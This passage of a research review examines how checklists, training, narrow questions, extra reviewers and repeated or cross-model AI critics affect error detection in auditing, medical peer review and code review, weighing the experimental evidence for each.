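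To test for acceptability bias, the researchers told some auditors that management had hired them and others that an independent audit committee had. The checklist increased acceptance more among those told that management had hired them. The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2017), concentrates on this narrower finding.

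These explanations don't fully fit the details. If a satisfactory list reassures auditors, those who marked more items as not disclosed should have judged the company more harshly. On average, auditors marked about two such items on the first list and three on the second, but the number didn't correlate with their ratings, so filling in the form seems to have mattered more than the result.

Without the list, auditors working for management gave the lowest ratings, although a wish to please the client should have affected them too. Each group had only about 14 people, so this may be noise.

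The cases were ambiguous by design, so nobody can say that the more lenient auditors were wrong. But they did not realize they had been less careful. Auditors in every group reported looking at the accounting critically. This problem differs from premature sign-off because these auditors did the step, recorded it truthfully, and still became less demanding about something else.

### Fraud stories and managers' motives

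In a 2017 article for Rotterdam School of Management, van Rinsum suggests that auditors should expect mistakes and think about why managers might want to misreport. Researchers have tested several ways to encourage this.

One alternative is to replace the checklist with a story. *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development*, by Bierstaker, Hanes Downey, Rose and Thibodeau (2018), reports two experiments. In the first, novices who read fraud stories developed a more expert-like understanding of how facts about fraud relate to each other than novices who read checklists. In the second, practising auditors who read stories made judgments closer to those of experts than auditors who used checklists did.

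Each story was a one-page account of a real case from the US regulator's files. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022) report in *Fraud Risk Assessment* that a large audit firm that took part in the research has since changed its fraud training.

Stories may have worked better than lists because a story can explain how "pressure to raise capital" led managers to fake "rapid growth in revenue", while a list presents the two separately. However, the experiments measured agreement with experts, not whether auditors found a fraud. A story about fake sales might also make auditors slower to think of hidden debts.

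Another approach is to have auditors reason from what managers want. For a 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, Simon prompted some auditors to link warning signs and odd figures to management's goals. For example, a company may have let many customers buy more on credit without setting aside more money for unpaid bills. Either fact alone may look harmless, but if managers badly want another year of rising profits, the two together suggest that the company is selling to customers who may never pay and hiding the expected losses.

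Auditors with the prompt identified more of the risks that were relevant to the actual fraud, but no more risks in total. Auditors who identified more relevant risks also planned more tests that targeted the fraud. This is only a correlation, and better auditors may do well at both. But it suggests why Asare and Wright found no benefit from a high overall rating, since auditors can't choose a useful test without some idea of how the managers might be cheating.

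Requiring auditors to write down the figures they expected before seeing the actual ones did not add to the benefit of Simon's prompt. This is surprising, because writing down expectations should make odd figures easier to notice.

Thinking about the company as a whole seems to help with other audit risks too. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding recorded the reasoning of experienced auditors as they identified a client's main risks. Those who relied more on building a picture of the client and searching until nothing in it seemed contradictory performed better, even though the evidence they gathered was no different in amount, breadth or depth. Their advantage came from interpreting the evidence, the part of the work lists help with least. Most participants ignored a checklist the researchers had provided.

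### Are these alternatives also procedures?

Simon's prompt is a procedure, because an audit firm could print it on a form and require everyone to answer. Like the scenarios in code review, it gives people something to work out. The question is always the same, but a good answer depends on the client, so a manager can't prepare for it as easily as for a known list of tests.

It is also harder to enforce. An audit firm can see whether someone has filled in the box, but a bored auditor could write "management wants to meet its profit target" for every client, and it would usually be true. Simon's participants had agreed to take part in a study and had only one case to think about, so they were probably more willing to answer properly than an auditor on the twentieth file of the season.

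*Beyond the numbers*, based on interviews with 26 experienced auditors, identifies six methods for assessing managers' motives, but emphasises that auditors also need a sceptical and analytical mindset. An auditor can learn from the methods what to think about and still not be suspicious enough to pursue an uncomfortable answer.

Firms can more easily enforce a rule that auditors consult someone else. In two experiments with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners, participants were more inclined to consult their firm's experts about fraud when the rule to do so was mandatory and binding than when it was advisory. They also rated the risk of fraud higher under the binding rule.

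Managers' awareness of the audit can even be useful. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand*, which describes research reported in 2025, says that auditors may prevent some fraud by signalling that they will reason about how managers would deceive them. An auditor can do this without revealing which invoices they will ask about. The research concerns deterrence, though, and a manager who commits fraud anyway may be one who hides it well.

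### The case for keeping lists

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that the experiments have made checklists seem worse than they are. Much of the criticism applies to generic lists whose users combine the answers by intuition. They suggest that firms could adapt the list to the client and use a formula to turn the answers into a risk rating. Wood proposes something similar or, alternatively, having the senior auditor fill in the list and a more experienced manager decide the rating.

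The choice of items on the list also matters. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors most often use to assess fraud risk are less effective than some they use less often. In an experiment described in *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* (2015), 89 auditors used one of two practice aids. Those whose aid also covered whether executives had the skills to carry out a fraud gave higher risk ratings, which are useful only if they go to companies where fraud is more likely.

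The evidence for lists is stronger where nobody is hiding anything. Van Rinsum and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Bierstaker and Thibodeau, in which auditors with a questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Such a control might require one person to approve an invoice and another to pay it. If that rule is missing, the problem is much like a forgotten step, and an auditor who asks about it will probably find out.

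Lists can also help beginners, if they have the right structure. *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* reports two experiments, with 115 and 78 accounting students, in which novices rated fraud risk more as experts do when the aid reflected how experts organise their knowledge. Ward (2025), in *Strengths and weaknesses of the checklist approach to auditing*, adds that checklists promote consistency and accountability. A firm with thousands of junior auditors can't rely on each one to remember every requirement, so a list might improve its worst audits even if it doesn't help with the best ones.

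Following a reliable decision aid can also protect an auditor legally, which is an awkward advantage when the aid misses fraud. In an experiment with a hypothetical lawsuit, jurors blamed an auditor more for overriding a reliable aid than for not using one, and were more forgiving of an auditor who had followed a reliable aid's recommendation. An auditor who suspects fraud despite the aid's reassuring result therefore has more to fear legally from overriding the aid than from following it.

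Filling in the list may also change little about the audit. *Auditor identification of fraud risk factors and their impact*, by Mock and Turner (2005), examined the files of 202 clients of three large firms. Auditors changed the planned tests or assigned more experienced staff in 20% of audits in the first year and 31% in the second. Many of the other audits may not have needed changes, but a list of warning signs can't help auditors find a fraud if they carry out the audit just as they would have without it.

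Boritz and Timoshenko's formula would treat the same answers the same way every time, so irrelevant facts wouldn't dilute the rating. But managers who worked out the formula could make the company score well. Varying the tests offers some protection. In a survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Risk assessment response processes for auditors*, 41% of auditors had changed their approach in response to the risks they identified, and they were more likely to add unpredictable tests when the risk was fraud.

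## How training and narrow questions change what peer reviewers find

In experiments, referees miss most of the serious errors in a manuscript, even though they are usually experts in the field and rarely have to outwit anyone as an auditor does, because scientists usually want their work to be right. Short training helps only a little. Beginners did much better at one part of the job when a tool gave them narrow questions about what a paper should report.

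### Three errors out of nine

Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the main experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal, and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They disguised three published reports of randomised trials by changing the titles and removing the authors' names, then added nine major and five minor errors to each. The trials covered subjects, such as medical records, that doctors in any specialty could judge.

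The 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They most often spotted biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding which patients get which treatment. They did worse on errors about the context of the study. In an earlier experiment at the same journal, reviewers commented on about two of the eight errors in a single paper.

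The journal's ordinary reviewers might do even worse than those in the study. Fewer than half of the reviewers the researchers considered agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (an average of 2.11 against 2.67). All the participants knew that the papers were part of a study. Some looked a paper up, realised that it contained deliberate errors, and searched harder.

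### What a low count measures

Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, wrote in Times Higher Education that none of 300 reviewers in the earlier test had found more than five of the eight errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied in a letter that she had been one of the reviewers and hadn't known the paper was part of an experiment. She had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She is sure that many others also wrote just enough to "hole the paper below the waterline" and went back to their own work.

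A reviewer who stops after three errors because they are enough to condemn the paper scores three out of eight, the same as one who reads every line and recognises only three. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many errors the first reviewer could have found. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped for this reason.

But stopping early can't explain all of the missed errors. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection can't have stopped because they had already found enough to reject the paper. At least 30% of the first paper's reviewers did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that such reviewers reported fewer errors than those who rejected the papers. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, one of the trial's worst flaws, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

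The low counts are harder to interpret for reviewers who did recommend rejection, because they may have stopped once they had enough reasons to reject the paper. An editor deciding whether to publish may need only one fatal flaw. But if the authors correct the three flaws a reviewer listed and submit the paper to another journal, the other errors remain. Early stopping can also hide differences between reviewers. A reviewer who could have found four errors and one who could have found eight might both stop at three, so the experiment may understate how much skill or training matters. The BMJ sent its reviewers its standard guidance, and we don't know how many more errors they would have listed if the editors had explicitly asked for all of them.

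### Short courses for reviewers

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at the start to a full day's workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The training came after the first paper had been reviewed. The workshop covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. The package used the same materials, including a CD-ROM with exercises. Reviewers received the second paper two or three months after the training and the third about six months after that.

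| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Recommended rejecting it | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more major error out of nine, but even the best group missed about two-thirds of them. On the third paper, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit had faded. They may be right, but the self-taught group was still 0.66 errors ahead, which is also consistent with a modest lasting effect.

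The effect on recommendations seems to have lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Every test paper deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones or just made them harsher.

Training did not significantly change how long people spent on a review, which was a little under two hours with or without it. The trained reviewers may have found more because they recognised more of what they read, or because they knew better where to look.

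Research on other short courses is no more encouraging. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* found that a four-hour workshop for experienced reviewers had no detectable effect on their later work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not improve the quality of their reports, although results varied considerably between trials. A more recent review by Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve error detection.

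Longer training might do more. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most of the characteristics it examined, including academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal or statistics, did not predict higher ratings. Editors' ratings are an imperfect measure, though, because an editor can't see what a reviewer missed.

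### Beginners with a list of narrow questions

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues gave reviewers a much smaller task. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a manuscript about a randomised trial. Each reviewed one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool that prompts reviewers to check whether specific pieces of information are present.

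The tool covers nine areas. Eight come from CONSORT, the standard guideline on what a report of a randomised trial should contain. They include how the researchers generated the random sequence, how many participants they lost at each stage, and what harms the treatment caused. The tool breaks each area into bullet points, and the reviewer marks the information for each as present or absent. If any is absent, the whole area counts as incompletely reported.

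The ninth area is outcome switching. Before a trial begins, researchers are supposed to state in a public register which outcome they will treat as the main one. If they register deaths after a year and then present pain after a month as the main outcome, they may have picked whichever looked better. The COBPeer user opens the register entry, compares it with the manuscript, and records whether the main outcome has changed. At the end, the tool generates a review listing what is missing.

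Users first practised on two extracts for each CONSORT area and received detailed feedback. They got 60% of these exercises right on average. Chauvin and colleagues then asked them to spend at most half an hour on the manuscript but did not time them.

The researchers compared the results with the reviews that 24 journals had already received for the same manuscripts, from an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. They counted a problem as found if any of the journal's reviewers had raised it. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess earlier research) checked every manuscript to establish the right answers. The experts counted information as missing only if its absence would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review.

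| Measure | Beginners with COBPeer | Journals' usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported areas detected (sensitivity) | 86% | 20% |
| Adequately reported areas left alone (specificity) | 61% | 77% |
| Switched main outcomes detected (sensitivity) | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched main outcomes left alone (specificity) | 77% | 98% |

Beginners working alone found over four times as many of the reporting gaps as the journals' reviewers did together. They also raised more false alarms, about two per manuscript compared with one.

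The specificity figures can be misleading about these false alarms, because they don't show what share of complaints were wrong. Across all nine areas, the beginners made 593 complaints, of which 241 (41%) were wrong. The journals' reviewers made 211, of which 131 (62%) were wrong. So an editor had more reason to believe a complaint from a beginner using the tool than one from a journal's reviewer. The journals' reviewers complained about 19% of the inadequate areas and 20% of the adequate ones, so their complaints were practically no guide to whether something important was missing. They may have wanted more detail for reasons that the experts' narrow standard didn't cover.

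The tool worked best on questions with a plainly factual answer. For trial registration, the beginners flagged 89% of the inadequate reports and correctly passed 95% of the adequate ones. For harms, they flagged 69 of the 71 inadequate reports but also 44 of the 48 adequate ones. An editor could have done almost as well by asking every author for more about harms. The beginners also flagged many adequate reports of participant numbers, and these two areas produced 107 of the 241 false alarms.

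The design of the tool probably explains some of this, because it fails an area for any missing detail, while the experts could decide that a detail didn't matter. The beginners had also struggled with harms and participant numbers in training. When Chauvin and colleagues asked the experts to reconsider all 372 false alarms from both groups, the experts changed their minds about only eight. Their judgments were at least consistent, although a different standard would have given different numbers.

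Wrongly suggesting that authors switched their main outcome is more serious than a false alarm about incomplete reporting, after which they may only have to add a sentence. The beginners caught 22 of the 36 switches and wrongly reported 19 in the 83 other manuscripts. The journals' reviewers caught four and made two false reports. An editor using the tool would have to check each reported switch against the register before writing to the authors, but this should take much less time than checking every manuscript from scratch.

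The comparison favored the beginners, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. The beginners had a single task, were trained for it, and knew they were in a study. The journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and nobody had specifically prompted them to check its reporting, though all the journals endorsed CONSORT. In the security experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling programmers what to look for accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the same could be true here. The beginners were volunteers, and 36 of the 167 who registered never completed a review.

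Still, the result is the best evidence so far that procedure can make up for missing expertise. The tool shows a beginner where to look, lets them recognise errors by comparing the paper with a description or a register entry, and writes the report. But it covers only errors that someone can define in advance as missing information or a mismatch between two documents. If researchers gave the new treatment to everyone who arrived on a Monday and the old one to everyone who arrived on a Tuesday, and said so in the paper, a reviewer could truthfully mark the method as reported. Many BMJ reviewers missed this sort of biased randomisation, and completeness questions are not designed to catch it.

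### Suggesting a guideline and making someone apply it

If the questions themselves were enough, journals could simply send them to their existing reviewers. Several trials have tested this.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of two changes to peer review at Medicina Clínica, a medical journal in Barcelona. The trial tested, separately and together, adding a statistician to the usual reviewers and suggesting that the clinical reviewers use a reporting guideline such as CONSORT. Adding a statistician improved manuscripts by 5.5 points on a quality scale (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a guideline improved them by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (−0.3 to 2.1).

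*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, a later trial by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues at the same journal, combined the two. A senior statistician checked each manuscript against the relevant guideline and wrote requests for whatever was missing. The journal sent these requests along with the usual reviews for 51 randomly chosen papers, and sent only the usual reviews for the other 41. Of the papers with the extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others.

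The result on the trial's main measure was less decisive. The extra review raised quality by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero. Four papers in the comparison group received the extra review by mistake, and grouping papers by the reviews they actually received raises the estimate to 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63). This regrouping weakens randomisation's protection against bias, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

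The statistician spent about 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 minutes writing the extra review, which contained 13 or 14 suggestions on average. The statistician was also the trial's lead researcher, who presumably had a strong interest in doing the reviews well. Someone hired by a journal to apply the guideline might not be as diligent.

Authors were less willing to follow these suggestions than those from ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of meeting high standards so late in the research. An author can still add a forgotten date, but can't plan the sample size after the study is over.

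*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of reminders. It describes two trials, one covering reports of randomised trials at seven journals and the other covering plans for such trials at one journal. For a random half of the manuscripts in each trial, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each. The email asked reviewers to check these items and request anything missing.

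The 243 published reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. For the 178 published plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The plans left more than half of the items inadequately reported, so there was room for improvement.

In *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) then read the reviews of 533 of the manuscripts to find out what had gone wrong. With the email, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on 21.1% of the items, compared with 13.1% without it, a gap of 8.0 percentage points. The gap shrank to 4.2 points when Ramirez and colleagues counted only requests about manuscripts that the journals later published, and to 2.6 points for only requests that the authors met.

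The researchers attribute part of this loss to rejected manuscripts, but rejections can't explain why published articles didn't improve. The calculation leaves out requests about unpublished manuscripts but keeps those manuscripts in the total. Among published manuscripts alone, the researchers' counts imply that reviewers queried 20.5% of items with the email and 13.0% without it, nearly the same gap as before. Authors adequately addressed a little over half of the requests in both groups, which leaves a gap of about 4.6 points, or roughly half an item per paper. The confidence intervals of both trials include a difference of that size. The emails may therefore have helped slightly, but by less than the one extra item the researchers had decided would be worthwhile.

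Most of the potential benefit was lost before the authors were involved. Individual reviewers who were due to get the email queried only 9.0% of the items, compared with 5.6% for other reviewers. For more than half of the manuscripts in the email group, no reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline. A few reviewers (7%) had finished before the email could reach them. The others may have overlooked it, decided that reporting wasn't their job, or checked the items badly. Speich and colleagues suspect that reviewers with a heavy unpaid workload don't want more tasks.

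COBPeer and the emails covered much of the same material, but COBPeer's users had to answer every question to finish, while the emailed reviewers could ignore the list. The comparison is only suggestive evidence about required versus recommended steps, because COBPeer's users were also volunteers with nothing else to check, and none of these studies randomly assigned similar reviewers to the tool or the email.

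Giving reviewers the evidence doesn't seem to be enough either. According to Speich and colleagues, a trial by Jones and colleagues gave reviewers each study's registered main outcome, but this didn't make published articles more likely to match the register. COBPeer's users had to find the register entry themselves, but they also had to compare the outcomes and record an answer.

Speich and colleagues recommend that journals pay expert reviewers to check reporting, and they cite two trials as showing strong improvements. One is the later Barcelona trial, whose main result was uncertain. The other, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), had a CONSORT expert evaluate manuscripts for BMJ Open, but it included only 24 manuscripts. The evidence for assigning someone to check reporting is better than the evidence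 for reminders, but less solid than Speich and colleagues suggest. Ramirez and colleagues mention journal staff and AI tools as possible alternatives.

### The appeal of a positive result

Even a capable reviewer may not examine every paper equally hard. Emerson and colleagues tested this in 2010 with two versions of an invented report of a randomised trial, one finding that the treatment made a difference and the other that it didn't. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, says that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version. Both versions contained five subtle planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*.

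Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version reporting no difference (a 17% detection rate) and 0.41 in the positive version (8%). Reviewers were also more likely to recommend publishing the positive version.

Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences in the reviewers' skill or conscientiousness are unlikely to explain the gap. Similar reviewers apparently looked harder for faults, or were more willing to report them, when the result was disappointing. This also helps explain why BMJ reviewers who rejected a paper reported more errors than those who didn't. Besides rejecting papers because they found errors, reviewers may find more errors in papers they already dislike.

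The experiment can't show whether reviewers were less critical of the positive result because they wanted it to be true. Orthopaedic surgeons presumably like to hear that a treatment works, but they may also have found the positive result more plausible or the negative one less interesting. Some extra suspicion of a negative result can be reasonable, since a badly run trial can miss a real benefit. That wouldn't justify overlooking the same errors when the result is positive, because a badly run trial can also produce a benefit that isn't there.

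Giving all reviewers the same form does not necessarily stop a study's result from affecting their answers. Emerson and colleagues asked reviewers to score the methods section in one of two versions of a paper. The sections were identical, but the average score was 8.24 in the version with a positive result and 7.53 in the other. A question such as whether the trial has a registration number leaves less room for this influence than a request to rate the methods. For questions that need judgment, an editor could ask reviewers to assess the methods before showing them the results. That would keep the results from influencing the first assessment, but reviewers would still know the results when checking them for errors.

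## What more reviewers and repeated passes add

A journal that can't make its referees more careful can still add another referee. Many software teams require a second approval, and a user can run an AI critic eight times for a few dollars. These extra reviews add less when they miss the same errors as the first.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

The formula for pairs of code readers extends to teams of any size. If each of n reviewers independently finds a given error with chance p, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

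1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Three careless reviewers would then find more errors together than one careful reviewer who finds 60%, so an organisation could make up for carelessness by adding people.

This depends heavily on the reviewers' misses being independent. Suppose half of the errors are ones that no reviewer would recognise, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each reviewer still finds 30% overall, but three find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 0.468, or 47%. Ten would find just under 50%, compared with 97% if their misses were independent. The example is extreme, but the formula gives too high a figure whenever some errors are harder than others for everyone.

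False alarms add up in the same way. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound passages, 27% of sound passages will draw at least one objection. An organisation could cut false alarms to 3% by acting only when at least two of the three object. But with p = 0.3, the team would then catch only 22% of errors, fewer than the 30% one reviewer would catch alone.

### Larger inspection teams

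Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the size of inspection teams on a real project at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, developers carried out 88 inspections of new code, in pieces averaging about 300 lines. For each piece, the experimenters randomly chose the number of teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

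Pairs of reviewers found more defects per line than single reviewers did, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two separate pairs also found no more than one pair did.

This is puzzling, because in the typical inspection no defect appeared on more than one reviewer's list. While reading alone, reviewers in teams of four also found about as many defects each as reviewers in pairs. Porter and colleagues suspect that the larger teams discarded some real defects at the meeting where they agreed on a final list, since teams of four dropped a larger share of the suspected defects. Most of what they dropped was probably wrong or trivial, because only 13% of the issues reviewers had written down before the meeting were true defects. But nobody established how many real defects the teams lost.

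The experiment may also have been too small to show a benefit. A typical piece of code yielded only three or four true defects, and just 13 pieces went to a single team of four. Such small numbers also make the low overlap less surprising, because two people who each find one or two defects out of ten will usually have none in common by chance alone.

Supporters of inspection meetings argue that discussion reveals defects nobody noticed alone. In this experiment, 30% of the defects first came up at the meeting, but Votta had previously found only about 5% for design inspections. Porter and others had found a similarly small gain among graduate students, offset by defects the students had noticed beforehand but never reported at the meeting. Collecting everybody's written list would avoid such losses but keep all the false alarms.

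Records of ordinary projects don't settle whether adding reviewers reduces defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, examined the software toolkit Qt and the browser Chrome. Leaving out the number of reviewers and other measures of review did not make their statistical models worse at explaining defects found after release. This is weak evidence against adding reviewers, because the parts of a program with more reviewers also tended to have had more defects in the past. The study also counted everyone who had reviewed a component, not how many people read each change.

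### Relying on the other checker

People may put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In the two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some shared the cross-checking with a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team. Individually, they made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined results were no better than one person's.

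A 25% drop should not cancel the benefit of a partner. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures and each partner in a pair finds 45%, two independent partners still find about 70%. So the partners probably skipped many of the same checks, unless people working alone already found nearly everything. When partners expected individual feedback, each found about as many failures as someone working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

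Loafing seems to depend on the task. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. Some worked alone. Others believed a partner was inspecting the same images before or after them, but could not see the partner's results. People working alone found 40% of the letters and the pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that the formula gives for two people working alone. The pairs also raised more false alarms over the 320 images, an average of 3.0 against 1.6 for people working alone.

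This is close to the ideal case for redundancy. The first inspectors found 50% of the letters and the second inspectors found 46%. If their misses were independent, together they should have found 73%, which is almost exactly what happened. Several participants found each letter, so none was invisible to everyone.

In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that they thought their partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, less than first inspectors (8.9) but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6). For the last quarter of the images, Cymek removed the marks, as if a reliable partner had become tired. The second inspectors then found 34% of the letters, about the same as people working alone (36%).

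In earlier studies that Cymek reviews, some second checkers did reduce their effort. People who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, although those who followed an unreliable colleague did not. In a simulation of chemical production, second checkers who could see the first checker's results and had other work to do also made much less effort. First checkers did not reduce their effort in the chemical study or in Cymek's own experiments.

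Refereeing a paper is more like checking a document than searching for a letter, so it seems sensible to hide the first referee's comments from the second until both have finished.

Sharing a review request also creates the risk that nobody starts the review, because each member of the team may assume that somebody else will. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes this bystander effect and reports that randomly assigning one of the three most suitable people largely removed it. But *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026), a study of over 66,000 changes at Mozilla Firefox, found that group requests were associated with higher review quality and no noticeable difference in speed. Developers may send different kinds of changes to groups, so the group requests may not have caused the better reviews.

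### Running the same model again

AI critics are cheap to run repeatedly. The best system in Litvak's test of planted errors cost about 30 cents a paper. But when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the repeats found no additional errors. Litvak did not vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found a larger gain from repeated readings. An OpenAI model reviewed short Python programs that an Anthropic model had written. Dong counted a program as defective if it passed the tests that the reviewer could see but failed a hidden set. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the 110 defective programs, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. Independent readings would have flagged about 60%, so the reviewer was mostly missing the same defects each time. The eighth reading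 still added about two percentage points, though.

The eight readings also flagged 16% of the correct programs. About 11% of all the programs that passed the visible tests were defective. At that rate, giving 1,000 programs eight readings each would flag about 32 defective ones and 143 correct ones. Pooling 20 readings from three models would raise these figures to about 52 and 321.

Repetition may have helped in Dong's study but not in Litvak's because Litvak's models had already listed nearly everything they could find. The best one made about 51 comments per paper. Dong counted only faults the reviewer considered serious enough to block the program, so a small change in how serious a fault seemed could change the verdict. Randomness also matters. When Dong ran an Anthropic reviewer at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, the verdicts differed between readings for only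 3 of the 110 defective programs.

One way to limit false alarms is to have a model filter the combined reviews. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model merge several reviews of the same code change, keeping the points that seemed valid and discarding the others. In the best case, this raised the F1 score, which rises with real issues found and falls with false alarms, by 44%. That gain could come from fewer false alarms, more issues found, or both.

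### Adding a different model

Different models found different errors in Litvak's papers. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the number of errors caught from 71 of the 100 to 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised it to 93. Refine.ink, one of those tools, added the most to what the best model had found, but it cost about $50 a paper.

Even these systems missed the same errors more often than chance would produce. The best systems from the five companies caught 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 errors. If their misses had been independent, those five alone would have left about two errors uncaught, but the whole collection left seven. Pooling also creates a lot of reading. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and nobody knows how many were right.

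A pool may also do better just because one of its members is better. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The difference may be due to GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than to the pair's diversity. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair.

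Song's mixed pair also found less than the 64% expected if the two reviews' misses were independent, and these were among the better runs. Other pairs of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found as little as 44.7%, although pairs of Claude reviews varied just as widely, from 30.0% to 42.7%.

A second model can even make the work worse if its corrections take effect automatically. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 competition problems. A reviewer then read each program without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version. The researchers measured how many of the final programs worked, not how many errors the reviewer noticed:

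| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Claude greatly improved Codex's programs, but they were still no better than programs Claude wrote without review. Codex also improved its own programs when it reviewed them, so the reviewer doesn't always need to be a different model. In this experiment, the gains seem to have depended more on the reviewer's ability and how much there was to fix than on whether the writer and reviewer were different models.

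### Errors that nobody looks for

Whether to repeat a review or change the reviewer depends on why the first review missed the error. A small test in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) includes an example of each. Models from four companies used the same fixed checklist to audit a short specification with five seeded errors, three times each. Claude missed a mismatch between two files in one run but found it in the other two, so repeating the audit was enough. xAI's Grok missed an outdated reference in all three runs, while every other model found it every time. Running Grok again would probably not have helped, but adding any of the other models would have.

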